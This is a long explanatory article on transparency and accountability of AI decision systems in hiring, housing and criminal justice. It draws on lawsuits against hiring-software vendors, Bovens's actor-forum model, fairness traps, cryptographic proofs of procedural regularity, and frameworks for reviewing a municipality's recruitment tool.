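# Transparency and accountability of AI systems in use: sociotechnical accounts and the evidence for them

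## What transparency, accountability and "sociotechnical" mean

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort people, for example to decide which patient a doctor sees first, who gets a loan or whose application a recruiter opens. The people affected, and the bodies that supervise these organisations, want to know how the sorting works and who answers for it when it goes wrong. Transparency means that a particular audience can get information that answers the questions it has reason to ask. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In sociotechnical accounts of AI, both depend on the model and its code, and also on the organisation that runs the system, the people who work with it and the bodies that oversee it.

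Eightfold AI, a company in Santa Clara, California, sells employers hiring software built around a model that compares candidates with vacancies. According to Eightfold, the model scores a candidate for a particular job from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, so the same person can score differently for different jobs. The software can rank a job's candidates by score. A recruiter who hovers over a name sees a breakdown of how relevant the candidate's skills, past work and job titles are. The company stresses that recruiters may view candidates in any order and hire anyone they choose.

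In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that the company also gathers data from third-party online sources, that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates, and that applicants can neither see the resulting report nor correct it. Eightfold does not dispute that the score exists, but it denies the allegations. Its spokesperson said that the tool uses data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*).

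An applicant wants to know that there is a score, what data went into it, whether the data are right and how to get a mistake fixed. Erin Kistler, one such applicant, wants "to know what's being collected about me and shared with employers" (New York Times, quoted in the National Law Review). A recruiter wants to know what separates a 3.5 from a 4 for this vacancy, and when to distrust either score. The vendor needs to know whether the model predicts well across its customers, and whether recruiters treat the score as one hint among several or as a cut-off. A regulator wants to know whom the employers reject, whether some groups fare worse, and which company is accountable for it. At present the recruiter can see a breakdown of the score by moving a mouse, while the applicant, if the complaint is right, gets nothing. Whether this system is transparent therefore depends on the audience.

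### A system with people in it

The word "sociotechnical" is older than the debate about AI. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi trace the idea to the Tavistock Institute, whose researchers studied the organisation of work in settings such as factories during the 1960s. A sociotechnical system combines human and technical resources in pursuit of a goal. The technical side consists of tools, machinery and software, and the social side of rules, procedures, metrics, roles, expectations and ways of coordinating. The system's performance depends on how the two sides fit together, so an investigator cannot simply attribute the outcome to one component.

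Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 2.5. The score may matter little if the employer's recruiters read every application, but it ends the application if they open only the top twenty. The code is the same in both cases, so even a complete copy of it would not tell the applicant which kind of employer this was. Errors can also originate outside the code. Novelli and colleagues point out that a discriminatory result can come from biased training data, a bug, a programmer's mistake, misuse, existing discrimination in society, or several of these at once.

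A drawback of this view is that if the outcome comes from the whole system, each participant can blame the others. Novelli and colleagues warn of "accountability gaps", where nobody is answerable, and also of the opposite, where overlapping procedures waste effort and still give victims no effective redress. A sociotechnical account therefore needs a way to determine who owes what to whom.

### Actor, forum and consequences

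Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from political science. Mark Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) about the European Union, but Cooper, Laufer and colleagues describe his framework as particularly influential in work on algorithms (*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022). Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough that a researcher could check whether accountability was present. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, the person or organisation that owes an account, and the forum to which the actor owes it. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

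The relation has three phases. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explains and justifies it. The two then debate, and the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in every case, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. A body other than the forum may impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish and relies on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

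The law that Kistler and Bhaumik invoke contains all three phases. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. These companies must make certain disclosures and let people review and correct what is reported about them, and they face damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. The Act also covers businesses that use the reports, but the duties at issue here fall on "consumer reporting agencies", and Eightfold denies that it is one. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argued in April 2026 that it makes software which employers use internally, on information that applicants provide. In July, still seeking dismissal, it told a federal court that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's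 *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). A federal consumer agency said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic hiring scores, but Built In reports that the Trump administration has since withdrawn that guidance. In Bovens's terms, the parties dispute whether Eightfold is an actor that owes this account.

Meanwhile Eightfold publishes a good deal. Its web page on the model explains the inputs and the score, and the company says it provides this information whether or not New York City's law on hiring tools covers the model. Bovens would not count the page as accountability. It addresses the public at large, the company on its own telling does not wait for an obligation, and no reader can demand an answer to a follow-up question. He treats openness as a prerequisite of accountability, valuable because it may supply a forum with what it needs. (Critics of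 transparency as an ideal go further than this.)

Bovens also describes two complications that matter more for AI than they did for the EU. An organisation may face "many eyes", meaning several forums that each apply different criteria. For example, a court asks whether a rejection was lawful, while a professional body asks whether the recruiter met its standards. A forum may also face "many hands", when so many people contributed to a decision that no outsider can tell who did what. It can then hold the organisation as a whole to account, its head on behalf of everybody, every member for the whole, or each person in proportion to their own part. All four strategies assume a single organisation, but a hiring score involves at least two, the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it in its own work. Each has a ready reason to say the other is responsible.

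Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, complains that defining it as a social relation between an actor and a forum duplicates earlier work and blurs the difference between accountability and other constraints on power. He also objects to writers who take "sanction" to mean only punishment, but this hardly applies to Bovens, who chose the word "consequences" partly to include rewards. The first complaint is stronger, since a definition that counts journalists as forums covers a great deal. Older accounts are narrower because they begin with delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who answers to the principal for it. But a job applicant has delegated nothing to Eightfold, so on a strict delegation model the vendor would answer to the employer and not to the applicant, who has the most at stake. Bovens allows for forums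 that are not principals, such as courts, which is a strong reason to prefer his scheme here.

Novelli and colleagues keep delegation and build on Bovens at the same time. They ask what must hold before anyone can be answerable, and they give three conditions:

- *Authority recognition.* The principal grants the agent authority to act, and the agent recognises that the forum may hold it to account. Without this, reporting is a favour.
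- *Interrogation.* The agent is open to scrutiny from outside. Someone accountable only to himself or herself is not accountable.
- *Limitation of power.* The forum can monitor and evaluate what the agent does with the delegated task, and this keeps the agent from using its power arbitrarily.

Interrogation matches Bovens's phase of debate fairly closely. Authority recognition corresponds to no phase in his scheme but to his requirement that the actor be under an obligation, and it is the condition most in doubt in the Eightfold case. Limitation of power overlaps with judgement and consequences but also includes supervision during the work, whereas Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. The two accounts differ on enforcement. Novelli and colleagues treat it as one of four goals that a policy may pursue, along with compliance, reporting and oversight, and they hold that a regime lacking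 one of these is a surrogate but not invalid for that reason. Bovens's definition excludes any arrangement under which the actor could never face consequences. His version is easier to test, because a researcher can find out whether a forum had any means of attaching consequences to its judgement.

### Responsibility, liability, explainability

A person can be responsible for a harm without being accountable for it. An engineer who chose training data carelessly may feel responsible for the rejections that followed, and may be right, without ever having to explain the choice to anyone. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who did not directly cause a harm, such as a corporate officer or the official who bought the system, may still be accountable for it because of their position in the hierarchy or their ability to give explanations.

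Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages. In *Mobley v. Workday* a job seeker accused Workday, another vendor of hiring software, of discriminating by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). These rulings decide whom the plaintiffs may sue and on what legal theory, but not whether the software discriminated. A vendor in that position could discharge its liability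 by paying a settlement and still give the applicants no account of why they were rejected.

Explainability is whether a person can get an intelligible reason for a model's output. Eightfold's breakdown by skills, work and job titles is an explanation of this kind. Even if it is excellent, the applicant has nobody to ask about it and lacks contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed.

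### Three things to see, and three reasons for not seeing them

Cooper and colleagues note that computer scientists have tended to treat transparency as a property of models, though some now extend it to the choice of problem and the origin of the data. It helps someone outside the organisation to distinguish three objects.

Transparency of the model covers its inputs, its method and its general performance. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* outlines how the software turns free text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), adds features that a person can interpret, and computes the score from these. A bias audit is also a form of model transparency. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) examined this model, and NetApp, an employer, has a summary on its website. The audit covers the model as a whole, so an applicant cannot learn from it why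 a particular application failed.

That would take transparency about a single decision, including the applicant's score, the data used and the rejection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act aims at something close to this, which is people's access to their own files. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that even if the courts apply the Act, it will probably not reveal enough to ensure that such systems are fair. Her doubt is understandable, because a thousand applicants could each check their own file without learning how they compared with the others.

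Transparency of the organisation concerns how the employer uses the score: whether it sets a cut-off, who may overrule the score and how often anyone does, what the logs record, and who reads them. Neither a technical paper nor a personal file contains this information, and a vendor may not have it either.

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, identified three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, which companies and states use to protect an advantage, stop people gaming the system or avoid scrutiny. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the way machine learning works at scale. A model combines so many inputs, in ways set by training rather than by a programmer, that its workings do not match the steps of human reasoning, and even an expert with full access may be unable to follow them.

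Each kind calls for a different remedy. A court order or a confidential inspection can overcome secrecy, but it does not help an applicant who cannot understand what is disclosed. Education, or an expert acting for the applicant, helps with this second kind. The third calls for simpler models, or for methods that approximate what a complex model does. In the Eightfold case, the plaintiffs complain of "closely-guarded algorithms", which is the first kind, but the embeddings would be hard to interpret even if the company published all of them. Burrell was writing about algorithms, and her scheme leaves out missing records, an obstacle that organisations create without meaning to. If nobody recorded whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it, none of these remedies can establish whether it happened.

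### What kind of evidence answers which question

Researchers have studied these matters with very different methods, none of which covers the whole system. An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation because the researcher decides who sees it, but participants seldom have a real job or a real applicant at stake. An official inquiry deals with real harm and can often compel witnesses, but it starts late and covers only the cases that somebody thought worth pursuing. The table uses a hiring score as an example to show the question that each kind of evidence can answer.

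| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Do recruiters decide differently, or catch more errors, when they see an explanation? |
| Field studies and surveys | What do recruiters and managers do with the score on an ordinary working day? |
| Public registers (published lists of AI systems in use) | Which organisations declare such a system, and what do they leave out? |
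| An audit law in practice | Do employers publish audits when the law tells them to, and does anyone check? |
| Purchasing rules and contracts | What information and which duties does the employer secure from the vendor? |
| Outside audits and live pilots | Does the system perform as the vendor claims when someone else tests it? |
| Disclosures by developers of general-purpose models | What can a vendor learn about a model that it builds into its own product? |
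| Official inquiries and court cases | After harm, who knew what, who had to answer, and what happened to them? |

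## Why opening up the system is said not to be enough

Even a complete copy of Eightfold's code would not show an applicant how recruiters use the score, or require any employer to reconsider a rejection. Sociotechnical writers give several distinct arguments that opening up a system is not enough, and these arguments are open to different objections.

### From seeing to governing

Calls for transparency usually rest on a chain of reasoning. An observer who looks into a system gains facts about it, the facts add up to knowledge of how it works, and with that knowledge somebody can govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of this ideal. Most of them support one of three premises:

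- *The view is partial.* Code, training data and test data together show a system at one moment, and a model that keeps learning will soon behave differently. Some facts leave no trace at all. A program might compute a stand-in for race in its memory and then discard it, and a freedom-of-information request would find nothing to release.
- *Seeing is not understanding.* Google's engineers had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, yet they could not say precisely where the fault lay. People learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it in its surroundings, more than by taking it apart.
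- *Understanding is not power.* Exposure changes conduct only if the exposed party has something to fear from it, or if some institution stands ready to use the information. Data brokers have so far outlasted the demands for openness about their trade. Where corruption continues after everyone knows of it, the public may simply become more cynical.

Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside a system cannot by itself make anyone accountable. They recommend looking "across" it, at the code, people and institutions that together produce the result. They also defend the theory that truth is something people and things achieve in their relations, rather than a match between a statement and a fact. The argument does not depend on this theory, because someone who thinks a false entry in a credit file is false simply because it doesn't match the facts can accept all three premises.

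The premises are convincing as claims about what can go wrong, but the article is theoretical and does not measure how often disclosure fails. Ananny and Crawford also accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code.

### A fair score in an unfair process

Publishing a test that shows a model treats groups equally may not be enough either, though a company might consider it more useful than publishing code. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of a whole process, such as hiring or criminal justice, and that the model is one component of it. A test result for the model holds for the whole process only if everyone else involved passes on the model's output unchanged, and people often don't. The paper describes five "traps" for designers who forget this.

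The framing trap is the mistake of assessing a tool without considering the people who use it. American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows it for one group but overrides a third of its detention recommendations for the other. The court then detains 30 in 100 from one group and 20 in 100 from the other, a disparity that would not appear in an assessment of the tool's recommendations alone.

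A designer falls into the portability trap by moving a system to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers prize reusable code, and they can see predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance as the same task. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity. A risk score designed for one court district can fail in another for the same reason.

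The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition of fairness for fairness itself. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. A mathematical proof can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one to use. The law also often depends more on the reasons for a decision than on its outcome. For example, firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing the same worker for poor attendance may be legal.

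The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people around it. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing power struggle. A sentencing score that measures dangerousness could likewise lead judges to favour prison over rehabilitation, because only dangerousness has a number. The solutionism trap is to start from the tool without asking whether to build one. If people miss court dates mainly because they are poor, help with transport may do more good than a better prediction.

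An obvious objection is that "context" can explain any result and therefore predicts none. When a court uses a fair tool, for example, the judges' behavior can explain either a fair or an unfair result. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They advise designers to draw the system's boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and to state what lies inside it whenever they claim fairness. This makes the claim testable, since court records could show whether judges override the tool more often for one group.

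The objection therefore applies to vaguer claims but not to specific ones of this kind. It applies more to Ananny and Crawford, because they do not state where their "assemblage" of human and non-human actors ends. Even an investigator who follows the advice of Selbst and colleagues must still choose which social element to include, and may pick the judge but miss the prosecutor.

### Blame with nowhere to land

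In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability. On her account, a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it, and is accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She argued that computing makes it harder to tell what caused a harm, whether anyone was at fault and who that was, and that the industry's contracts allow those to blame to avoid the cost. She named four barriers to accountability: "many hands", "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revised these barriers for machine learning.

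The problem of many hands already existed when companies assembled programs from modules that different teams had written. Now one team defines the task, another chooses a model, others tune it and others monitor it after release. They often build on a model that a large company trained for general use. Openness can even increase the number of people involved, because freely available toolkits and models make it easy to build on strangers' work.

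Cooper and colleagues use a system for detecting skin cancer to show how the next two excuses work together. The system is right 94 per cent of the time, so it makes about 600 mistakes among 10,000 patients. If one patient complains, the developer can call the mistake a regrettable bug of the kind all software has, but if somebody objects to all 600, the developer can reply that the model is performing as promised. The developer is then blaming the error rate as if it were a natural fact, although people decided that 94 per cent was good enough for release. Developers can also blame chance, because they usually shuffle the training examples, and a different order can noticeably change how well a tumour detector performs.

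Ownership without liability means companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Some vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Manufacturers may also blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Publishing the code would remove none of these excuses. Publishing a record of who chose the data, who set the threshold and who approved the release would weaken several, so the argument tells against one kind of disclosure and in favour of another. Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. Researchers could have shrugged off discrimination as an unavoidable effect of biased data, but instead they came to expect developers to correct for it. (Selbst and colleagues might reply that what developers correct is usually the model.)

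Cooper and colleagues also propose professional standards of care, audits at each stage of development, and strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. Strict liability avoids the "many hands" problem of finding who was at fault among many contributors, but it gives the victim compensation, not an explanation.

### Somebody has to look

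Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that publishing a system's records achieves little without a "critical audience" to examine them. Examining them takes time, skill and a willingness to find fault, all of which are scarce, and developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. The label "open" may also make people less inclined to examine the system.

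The evidence comes from two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry, using interviews, observation and documents. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that the model's openness made people contest its results less. Another was Pensim2, a British government pension simulation model. A developer who worked with it knew how its parameters entered the calculation but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. The United States Congressional Budget Office was competent to review Pensim2 because it used the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to question that type.

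These cases show that an open model can go largely unread, and that even insiders may understand only part of what they run. The evidence that openness makes people complacent is weaker, because it rests on the developers' impression. Kemper and Kolkman offer no comparable closed model that critics examined more closely, and people may have had few complaints about the Calculator because it was good.

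An audience can be as small as one journalist or tenants' association that reads the documents and acts for thousands who never read them. Sometimes the people affected organise themselves. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) describe how Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept its workers from sharing information about jobs. The workers got Turkopticon, a separate tool that exposed clients who treated them badly, and used it to act together for better work. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore call transparency meaningful only if it connects with people's lives and gives them some way to act. An organisation can also deliberately obstruct a capable audience, as in Ananny and Crawford's example of one that answers a request for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper.

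### Secrecy as a choice

A company that prefers secrecy could use these points to argue that there is little reason to publish information if outsiders do not understand what they see and hardly anyone reads the documentation. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) answer this argument by examining what organisations gain from secrecy.

A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for a principal who has different interests and cannot fully observe the agent's work. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisation that designs or uses a decision system as the agent. No system can directly measure what it is meant to find, such as the best future employee, so it relies on a proxy. The organisation pays to improve the proxy, but much of the harm from errors falls on the people it wrongly rejects. The organisation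 will therefore tend to invest too little in accuracy, or to invest in avoiding the mistakes that others will notice. News outlets, for example, report on released defendants who reoffend but seldom on defendants detained needlessly.

The same imbalance affects disclosure, because publishing information exposes the organisation to lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg expect organisations to resist disclosure more than the public interest warrants and to exaggerate their reasons. Automation moves this discretion to those who design or buy the system rather than removing it. Amazon once trained a CV-screening model on its own past hiring data, and the model put women at a disadvantage.

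One objection is that a private employer is not the public's agent, because the public has delegated nothing to it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws against discrimination give firms duties to the public and make them its agents for those purposes, though they admit that the scope of such duties is contested. This stretches the word "agent", but the diagnosis requires only that the organisation knows more than the people it judges and does not bear all the consequences of its mistakes. The analysis cannot show that a particular claim of secrecy is false, because an organisation with a motive to exaggerate may still be right.

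The commonest such claim is that people would game a published rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give the examples of tax audits and airport security checks, where full disclosure could help cheats and terrorists. Cofone and Strandburg answer that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
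2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they stand to gain.
4. The change improves their score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

The objection that disclosure lets people game a system applies only to a limited set of facts, such as the figures that trigger a tax audit. Job applicants cannot change their age or a hiring model's training data. If they learn that the model rewards knowledge of statistics, they can game it by merely adding the word to a CV, but studying statistics is not gaming. Even in the tax case, the objection is a reason to withhold the figures from taxpayers, but not from an oversight body.

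Trade secrecy is also a weak general argument against disclosure. Its main purpose here is to let innovators recover their investment before competitors copy them, but a public agency that commissions a custom system has already paid for the innovation through the contract. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that buyers who cannot judge a system's quality cannot reward the better product, so secrecy may protect investment in the wrong things.

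Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because arguments about incentives do not address it. Kroll and colleagues note that an explanation may reveal the data behind a decision, and that even the fact that someone was audited for tax can hint at their finances. Privacy concerns rule out publishing many individual decisions, but an organisation can still show people their own files or publish statistics on large groups.

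Cofone and Strandburg propose that an organisation first disclose how often its system errs, in which direction and for which groups. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. The proposal is attractive because error rates do not reveal the system's formula and give applicants little to exploit. However, an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot easily count those it wrongly turned away. The framing trap also recurs if the figures cover only the score and not the recruiter who uses it.

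### Two housing offices

Imagine two offices that rank applicants for public housing by points. Both add points for overcrowding, illness and time on the waiting list, and deduct points for unpaid rent. At each office, an applicant loses forty points because a clerk put another tenant's debt on her file.

The open office publishes its rule, including the weight of every item, but nobody can reverse its decisions. The applicant can calculate her correct score and see that she was given forty points too few. A tenants' association can check whether the weights are sensible and campaign to change them. The applicant can also take her story to a newspaper, and the embarrassment would be the kind of informal consequence that Bovens allows for. But the office does not have to answer her, and if it ignores the bad publicity, her place in the queue stays the same. Kroll and colleagues observe that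 people who have read a rule may still wonder whether it was applied to them, and she cannot be sure that the office followed its own.

The closed office keeps its rule secret, but a tribunal can inspect the rule and the files, question the staff and overturn results. If the applicant appeals, she will probably get her forty points back. The tribunal need not decide whether the clerk, the software vendor or a former landlord was at fault, since involving many people makes it harder to assign blame than to correct a mistake. But she does not know that unpaid rent counts, so she has little reason to appeal. If the office has made the same mistake in 200 files and ten people appeal, the tribunal may correct only ten. Voters also cannot judge whether the rule is a good one, because it is secret.

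The open office is transparent but barely accountable, while the closed office answers to a tribunal but tells applicants almost nothing. An applicant with an error in her file is better off at the closed office if she is persistent enough to appeal. A flaw in the rule itself is more likely to be found at the open office, where many more people can notice it. The closed office is probably easier to fix, because it could tell each applicant which entries lowered her score and how to appeal without revealing the exact weights. The open office needs somebody with the power to overrule it, and on Cofone and Strandburg's analysis it is unlikely to accept such oversight voluntarily. Neither rule shows what the staff do with the ranking.

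Much of the closed office's advantage depends on the tribunal's right to inspect. If the tribunal had only a summary written by the office, a programming error could go unnoticed through any number of hearings. A judge can check the sum by hand when the system is a short list of weights, but for a machine-learned model the tribunal would need the model, the data and an expert. How much access it needed, from submitting test cases to examining the model itself, would depend on the question. The strongest objection to sociotechnical writing that treats inspecting the system as a distraction is that an institution without technical access cannot tell whether an account is true, however great its legal powers. The objection holds, but so does the main claim that access, though necessary for some questions, does not supply the power to overturn a result.

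### Proof without disclosure

Kroll and colleagues agree that publishing source code is often insufficient, but add that it is often unnecessary. An organisation can use cryptography to prove certain facts about a secret rule without revealing it.

Before ranking anyone, the office publishes a commitment to its rule, *R*, which is a string of characters computed from the rule and a random number. The string hides the rule from outsiders but lets them detect whether the office later substitutes a different one. The office also publishes a commitment to each applicant's data, *x*. When it issues a score, *y*, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check to confirm that *y* = *R*(*x*) for the committed rule and data without learning either. Applicants can therefore know that the office used the same rule for everyone.

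Kroll and colleagues are concerned with procedural regularity, which means that an organisation makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to create logs that let the public check this.

Researchers have designed similar schemes for harder cases than a housing office. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* deals with surveillance orders, which courts keep secret so that suspects do not find out. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that they behaved consistently, and jointly compute overall statistics without pooling their secret records. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules are secret as well as the records. In *Verification Dilemmas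 in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) see a use for such proofs where disclosing regulators' own tools could make them easy to evade.

With these methods, outsiders can check a system without seeing it or taking its operator's word. The methods also narrow the case for secrecy, because an office that cannot publish its rule may still be able to prove that it followed it. Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that such tools work far better when designers build them in from the start. A proof also does not check whether the data are correct. If another tenant's debt is on the applicant's file, she will still be forty points short, even though the office can prove that it applied the right rule.

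## Frameworks for examining a system in use

To catch a mistake like the misplaced debt, somebody has to check not only the scoring rule but also how the office enters its data, what its suppliers do and what happens to complaints. Researchers have proposed frameworks for deciding where to look, and applying them to a single case shows how much they differ. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes how a municipality examined an AI recruitment tool before adopting it. The paper applies only its own framework, but it includes enough detail to try four others on the same facts.

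### The municipality's recruitment tool

The municipality hires everyone from senior managers to large numbers of temporary staff. For a senior post, it first writes a profile of the competences it needs. A recruiter and the hiring manager separately score each CV on a four-grade scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Nobody formally records the reasons for the shortlist. The shortlisted candidates take a personality test with an outside firm and have an interview. The recruiter checks references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

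The tool would take over some of this work. It removes applicants who do not meet a hard requirement, interviews the others by chat, scores each answer separately and ranks the candidates. The provider and the municipality jointly write a template that sets the questions, the scoring methods and the weights. The scoring combines fixed rules with language models and does not use the CV. Candidates see their total score, while the recruiter also sees the score for each question. The provider accepts that the tool is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which gives providers and deployers separate duties.

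For a minority of candidates, outsourced human evaluators do the scoring instead. The provider's documentation explained when this happened, but the results didn't show recruiters which candidates these evaluators had scored.

Brännström and colleagues compare three ways in which the municipality could use the tool:

- *Intake only.* The tool takes in applications and checks the hard requirements. People assess everyone who passes.
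- *Ranking for the meeting.* The recruiter and the hiring manager no longer score CVs. They work from the tool's ranking when they meet.
- *Automatic cut-off.* The meeting disappears, and only candidates above a threshold go on to the test and the interview.

The software is the same in all three. The researchers held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider. They then drew diagrams of the tool and of the existing process, and checked them with the people involved.

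### Records at every stage

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take their approach from English administrative law. A judge who reviews an official's decision generally does not ask whether it was the right one. The judge asks whether the official reached it properly, by considering the relevant facts, ignoring irrelevant ones, avoiding even the appearance of bias and not handing the whole decision to somebody else. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so judges are used to examining a process without a full account of what went on in the official's head. Cobbe and colleagues think that reviewers could examine automated decisions in much the same way, in companies as well as public bodies, provided that the organisation has kept the right records. They divide the process into four stages:

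1. *Commissioning* covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and the purchase.
2. *Model building* covers the collection and preparation of data, training and testing.
3. *Decision-making* covers deployment, everyday use and the consequences of each decision.
4. *Investigation* covers audits and the disclosure of information to outsiders.

At each step, the organisation works out who might have to answer to whom, and then which records they would need to do so. The records should be relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate, and understandable to their readers. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what staff actually do, because this often differs from what the manual prescribes.

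In the municipality's case, the commissioning file would contain its reasons for wanting the tool and a contract that obliges the provider to supply information. A reviewer using the file to trace who handles candidates' answers would probably discover the outsourced evaluators. The provider would hold most of the model-building records, such as the tests of its language models. At the decision-making stage, the reviewer would soon notice that the shortlisting meeting left almost no record. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity", which arises when people do not think to record something because they do not realise anyone will need it. Burrell's three sources of opacity do not include this obstacle.

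Reviewability is strongest on the early stages. An assessor can use the other frameworks to show that a score misleads recruiters, but they give less guidance on finding out who decided what "competence" should mean, which alternatives those people rejected and what the contract promised. Reviewability is weaker on what happens to the records afterwards, because a municipality could document everything and still have no one with the time or authority to act on the records.

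Keeping minutes of a meeting takes little effort. Storing every rejected candidate's chat is riskier, because the transcripts may be revealing if they leak and may interest police or intelligence agencies. Too many records can also make the useful ones hard to find, so Cobbe and colleagues advise against logging everything. They did not try the framework on a real system, and they say that organisations still need research on how to put it into practice. The municipality provides some indirect support, because it thought this gap worth closing and introduced routines for logging informal decisions after the assessment.

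### The recruiter's work

Good records would not show whether the tool makes recruiters better or worse at their jobs. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, built a framework for this purpose, which they call ADMAPS. It has three elements, each with three dimensions:

- *Human discretion* consists of professional expertise, value judgements and heuristics, the rules of thumb that people acquire through practice.
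- *Bureaucratic process* consists of resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies.
- *Algorithmic decision-making* consists of the data, the type of support (a prediction or a recommendation) and the degree of uncertainty.

An investigator examines one tool at a time, using interviews and observation to judge whether it helps each of the nine dimensions, harms it, or does both. Assessing all nine is meant to catch trade-offs, because a tool that suits managers may hinder staff.

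The municipality's four-grade scale illustrates such a trade-off. According to Brännström and colleagues, the scale is rough by design, because the recruiter and the hiring manager came to the meeting mainly with their own views of the candidates, formed by reading the applications. If the tool does the scoring, they arrive with more detailed numbers but no views of their own. That would harm professional expertise and, over the years, the rules of thumb that recruiters develop by reading CVs.

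Under bureaucratic process, the verdict might be favourable. Asking every candidate the same questions could support the municipality's equal-treatment policy, and the tool could save time when there are many temporary posts to fill. Staff would need training, for example to know that the tool scores each answer separately. Under algorithmic decision-making, an investigator would ask whether answers typed into a chat are the right data for judging a senior manager, and how much a small gap between two scores means. Overall, the ranking might serve the equal-treatment policy but weaken the judgement that good hiring also depends on. The other frameworks are less likely to reveal this loss of skill because they look for missing records or unanswered questions.

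ADMAPS describes an agency from the inside. It has no separate category for a supplier's staff, so an investigator could fill in all nine dimensions without learning about the outsourced evaluators. It also covers little of what a rejected candidate can do. Applying it properly takes time, and Saxena and colleagues spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. Before a tool is in use, an investigator can only ask staff what they expect.

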